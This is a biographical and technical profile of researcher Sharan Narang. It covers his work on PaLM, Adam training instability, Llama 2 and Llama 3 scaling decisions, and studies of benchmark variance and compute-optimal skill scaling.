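In the ordinary version, F can't start until A finishes. In PaLM, both take x as input, so the chips can compute them at the same time. The drawback is that F can't use the attention output from its own layer, although the next layer can. The patent by Narang, Chowdhery and Jacob Devlin, which Patent Leaderboard dates to July 2024, covers parallel layers. They were PaLM's first three authors, so they probably led the model's design, and Narang's role was clearly much larger than on T5.

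PaLM's main results came from few-shot prompting, with a few examples in the input and no fine-tuning. It beat earlier large models on 28 of 29 English-language benchmarks. It solved 58 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a grade-school math benchmark, after seeing eight examples with the reasoning written out. This technique, chain-of-thought prompting, leads the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, whereas WT5 gave its answer first. The previous best on GSM8K, 55 percent, came from a version of GPT-3 that had trained on 7,500 such problems and used a calculator and a separate program to check its answers. Children aged 9 to 12 average 60 percent. Narang and Chowdhery suspected that reading numbers one digit at a time helped PaLM.

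These were leading scores in April 2022, and current models do far better. Part of the progress came from getting better answers from the same model. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which Narang co-authored, had a model work through a problem several times and took its most common answer.

PaLM also tested how predictable scaling is. On 58 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of unusual language tests, the average score rose by a roughly constant amount each time the model grew by the same factor, with no sign of leveling off. On many individual tasks, though, scores changed little between the smaller models and then jumped at 540 billion parameters. A smooth average can hide these jumps because they happen at different model sizes for different tasks. A lab could therefore forecast its next model's average score fairly well without knowing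 which new abilities the model would have.

Strict scoring may explain some of the jumps. If a problem takes ten steps and a single mistake makes the answer wrong, improving the accuracy of each step from 80 to 95 percent raises the share of correct answers from 11 to 60 percent. The underlying skill would then be improving gradually, but knowing this is little help to someone who needs to know when a model will be able to do the whole task.

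The announcement discusses bias and risk only briefly. Narang and Chowdhery acknowledge that models trained on web text carry risks, and refer readers to the PaLM paper for an analysis of bias in the data and in the model's output. They add that this general analysis is not enough to understand the possible harms, which have to be studied for each particular use. They also say that safeguards against malicious use need further research. The post gives exact figures for the model's abilities but none for its biases, so people who read only the post would learn little about how serious those biases were.

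PaLM's few-shot results depended on putting worked examples in the input, which ordinary users rarely do. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), by other researchers at Google, had shown that fine-tuning a model on many tasks phrased as instructions helps it follow instructions for new kinds of tasks without examples. Narang was one of many co-authors on *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2022), which applied this method to PaLM.

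## What has he done at Meta, and where does he work now?

At Meta, Narang helped lead the Llama 2 project, worked on Llama 3 and co-wrote several studies on testing and forecasting language models. His first paper there dealt with a problem the PaLM team had run into at Google.

### Why very large training runs become unstable

While PaLM was training, its loss jumped suddenly dozens of times. After each jump, the engineers restarted training from a copy of the model saved about 100 steps earlier and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data, and the jump did not come back. The skipped batches caused no trouble when the model trained on them later in a different state, so the data alone was not the cause.

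In *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023) reproduced the problem at Meta with different chips, code and data. Narang was one of the paper's 17 authors. They trained models of 7, 30, 65 and 546 billion parameters. The two smallest trained smoothly, the 65-billion-parameter model was moderately unstable, and the largest had large spikes, most of which passed on their own within about a dozen steps.

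The team blamed Adam, the standard algorithm for adjusting a network's parameters. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and another, v, of their squares. It then changes the parameter in proportion to

m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant, here 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v cancels out the size of the gradients, so what matters is how consistent they are. If a gradient keeps changing sign, m stays near zero and the parameter barely moves. If the gradient is the same every time, m/√v is close to 1 or −1 and the parameter takes a full step. According to the team, a spike develops like this:

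1. The early layers learn useful features, and their gradients shrink far below ε. Their steps then fall almost to zero.
2. Because these layers have nearly stopped changing and each batch is very large (65,536 examples for the biggest model), every batch gives them almost the same gradient. The ratio m/√v approaches 1 or −1 across the layer, but ε still keeps the steps small.
3. The other layers go on changing until an unusual batch pushes the early layers' gradients above ε.
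4. All the parameters in those layers now take nearly full steps at once. The loss jumps, and the next gradients are even larger.
5. The gradients start to vary widely between batches, m/√v returns to its normal spread, and training usually recovers.

Skipping batches would work, on this account, because it removes the unusual batch that sets off the reaction.

Measurements from the 546-billion-parameter run support the theory. Before two of the spikes, four layers had gradients well below ε, and gradients in the early layers jumped one step before the loss did. The mathematical argument that such steps must make the loss diverge is weaker. Molybog and colleagues rely on the idea that a random vector in many dimensions is almost at right angles to the vector of its signs. That is wrong for independent, normally distributed numbers, because the cosine of the angle is √(2/π), or about 0.8,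 so the two vectors point in broadly the same direction. The team acknowledged that confirming Adam as the cause would require similar runs with a different algorithm.

Every remedy they considered has a drawback. A lower learning rate makes training slower, and smaller batches waste computing power on large clusters. A smaller ε is hard to combine with low-precision arithmetic, the technique Narang had helped develop at Baidu. In early high-precision experiments, the team prevented the dangerous pattern by watching for it and then lowering ε or resetting Adam's averages. They could not explain why the loss sometimes fails to recover.

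### Llama 2

The clearest evidence of Narang's seniority at Meta is the contribution appendix of *Llama 2*, by Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023). It lists him as one of six people under "Technical and Management Leadership", separately from seven science and engineering leads. It gives no further detail, so he may have led pretraining, fine-tuning or some other part of the work. The team also thanks two executives, Ahmad Al-Dahle and Manohar Paluri. Paluri and Narang had co-written a paper on sparse training in 2017, according to dblp.

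Meta trained Llama 2 in four sizes, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens of publicly available text. This was 40 percent more text than it used for the first Llama, and none of it came from Meta's own products. In July 2023 the company released three of the sizes for research and commercial use. It held back the 34-billion-parameter model because the team had not had enough time to red-team it, which means deliberately trying to provoke unsafe behavior.

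Each released size also came in a chat version. To make these, the team first fine-tuned the models on example conversations. Human raters then compared pairs of answers, and the team trained a second model to predict their preferences. The team then trained the chat model further to give answers that the second model scored highly.

The largest Llama 2 roughly matched PaLM with about an eighth of the parameters. It scored 68.9 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, where PaLM had scored 69.3. It beat PaLM on trivia questions (85.0 against 81.4) and on the programming test HumanEval (29.9 against 26.2). GPT-4 scored far higher than both, with 86.4 on MMLU and 67.0 on HumanEval. Llama 2 used SwiGLU and RMS norm, two of the changes that had helped in Narang's 2021 comparison, but Meta had already used them in the first Llama.

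Narang also co-wrote a follow-up, *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, in which Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023) raised Llama 2's input limit from about 4,000 tokens to 32,000. They continued training the models on longer sequences, which took less computation than training on long sequences from the start and worked about as well.

### Choosing the size of Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, credits Narang less specifically, as one of more than 200 "core contributors" who each worked on the project for at least two-thirds of its duration. The list is alphabetical by first name and gives no roles, so it doesn't show whether he led pretraining or any other part.

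The largest Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens with up to 16,000 GPUs. That took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, almost 50 times as many as the largest Llama 2. The team chose an ordinary Transformer over a mixture of experts to keep training stable, even though mixtures of experts had been among the few changes that clearly helped in Narang's 2021 tests.

The training run was too expensive to try at several model sizes, so the team used much smaller models to work out the best size. Training compute is roughly 6 times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so on a fixed budget, a larger model has to learn from less text. The team set budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOPs and trained models of different sizes, from 40 million to 16 billion parameters, at each one. Loss is higher for models too small to make full use of the data and for models too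 large to be trained on enough of it. Plotted against model size, the loss therefore forms a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point marks the best size for that budget.

The team then fitted a power law to these lowest points:

best number of tokens = A × C^α

where C is the computing budget. They found α = 0.53 and A = 0.29. Extending the law to the full budget, they arrived at 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what Meta used. The constants as printed actually give only about 10.5 trillion tokens, so the team presumably worked with more exact values. Raising α by 0.008 is enough to close the gap, which shows how sensitive such a long extrapolation is. Fortunately, the U-shaped curves flatten as budgets grow, so a moderate error in the size of a very large model does little harm.

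The team deliberately trained the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions for much longer than this optimum. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so when many people use it, the savings outweigh the cost of the extra training.

The team also wanted to predict benchmark scores, which, as PaLM had shown, don't always improve as smoothly as loss. They first used only the small models to measure how the probability assigned to the correct answer changed with computing power. They then added the Llama 2 models, which were good enough to show the upper part of the curve, and fitted an S-shaped curve linking that probability to the share of questions answered correctly. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the forecast was only slightly too low, although the final run used 3,800 times as much computing power as the largest of the small models. One accurate forecast is encouraging, but it does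 not show how well the method works on other kinds of tests.

### How far to trust benchmark scores

Labs often choose one training method over another because it scores a point or two higher, but such a difference can be luck. Narang's 2021 study did not measure how much its fine-tuned scores varied by chance. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), including Narang, measured this variation directly in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each, varying only the random starting values, and tested them on 13 benchmarks. The table shows some of the results. The spread is the standard deviation between the ten models, averaged over training.

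| Benchmark | Questions | Final score (%) | Spread (points) | 95% margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (finishing a description) | 10,042 | 70.08 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| MMLU, choosing a letter | 14,042 | 25.86 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| MMLU, comparing answer texts | 14,042 | 37.47 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 1,319 | 4.10 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.89 | 1.11 | 3.98 |
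| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.80 | 2.15 | 8.30 |

Short tests are the noisiest. On HumanEval, two runs of the same recipe can easily differ by 2 points. The margin of error is wider than the spread because it also allows for luck in which questions the test contains, which affects all ten models alike. The spread is the better guide for comparing two training methods on the same questions, but measuring it requires several training runs.

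The MMLU scores depended heavily on the test's format. In the standard format, the model sees four answers and picks a letter. After 210 billion tokens, the ten models still scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, so a lab that used this format to compare small models early in training would mostly be measuring noise. When the team instead compared the probabilities the model assigned to the text of each answer, the score rose to 37 percent and improved steadily during training. Large, fully trained models do better in the standard format (78.7 against 60.6 percent for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3).

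Madaan and colleagues also recommend tracking the probability of the correct answer instead of counting right and wrong answers. The first step of the Llama 3 forecast uses this probability. It usually rose more steadily during training, but on GSM8K the ordinary score was steadier.

Human judgment is another way to test a chat model, but it is slow and expensive. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing Benchmarks*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) asked whether benchmark scores could predict it. Narang is the last author and one of two corresponding authors. Meta paid 2,104 people to compare the four Llama 2 chat models with GPT-3.5 on 11,291 single questions and 2,081 longer conversations. At least three people rated each comparison on a scale from 1 to 7. The team compared these ratings with scores from 160 benchmarks.

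Scores on most benchmarks rose and fell with the human ratings. But models with better benchmark scores tended to get lower ratings for safety and for resisting attempts to draw out harmful or dishonest answers. The team suggested that more capable models may be easier to misuse, or that safety benchmarks may be poor. Benchmark scores had little relationship to ratings for help with language and for open-ended questions.

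The team also fitted a formula to three of the models and used it to predict people's ratings of the fourth. The predictions were mostly close, but four models from one family are very weak evidence. Any two measures that improve with model size will correlate, and with four data points a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Schaeffer and colleagues also report that three underlying dimensions account for all the correlations, but four models can never produce more than three. They caution against reading too much into the predictions.

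### Do knowledge and reasoning need different models?

The Llama 3 team found the best model size by measuring loss on one general collection of text. But a model learns many skills at once, and the best size for one may not suit another. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, using models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine computing budgets. Narang is the third of five authors. The first is Nicholas Roberts, then an intern at Meta, not the Adam Roberts who worked on T5.

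The team compared factual questions with programming tasks, which they used as a stand-in for reasoning. With the same amount of training compute, a larger model trained on less text did better on factual questions, while a smaller model trained on more text did better on programming. This held on a second group of datasets that the team had set aside to check the result.

One possible reason was that the training data contained about 58 percent factual text and only 20 percent code, so the team varied these shares widely at the smallest budget. The best model size for programming grew with the share of code, so the mix did matter. But when the share of relevant data was equal, factual questions still needed a larger model. The team suspects this is because facts are hard to compress. A model can use the same programming rule in many places, but it has to store unrelated facts separately.

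These results complicate the method used for Llama 3, because the best size depends on what the test text contains. At the smallest budget, changing that text moved the best size by more than 30 percent. The effect shrank as budgets grew, but was still above 10 percent at the three largest. The largest budget was about 13,000 times smaller than that of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, so the effect could be smaller still at full scale. The evidence is also about code, so it is weaker for other kinds of reasoning, such as mathematics or planning.

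### Last confirmed position and statements on risk

Narang's last confirmed employer is Meta. He worked in GenAI, the company's generative AI group, according to the February 2025 paper on human ratings and the March 2025 paper by Roberts and colleagues. That information is 21 months old as of December 2026, so he may have changed jobs since.

Narang has put his name to joint statements on the risks of AI. Touvron and colleagues argued that society gains overall when developers release language models openly, provided they do it safely. They added that their own testing had been in English and could not cover every situation, and that developers should run safety tests for their particular uses. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the team said it hoped that releasing its largest model would speed up a responsible path to artificial general intelligence. Papers with dozens or hundreds of authors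 are poor evidence of what any one of them thinks. Only Narang and Chowdhery signed the PaLM announcement, so its call for more research on safeguards against malicious use is closer to a personal statement.
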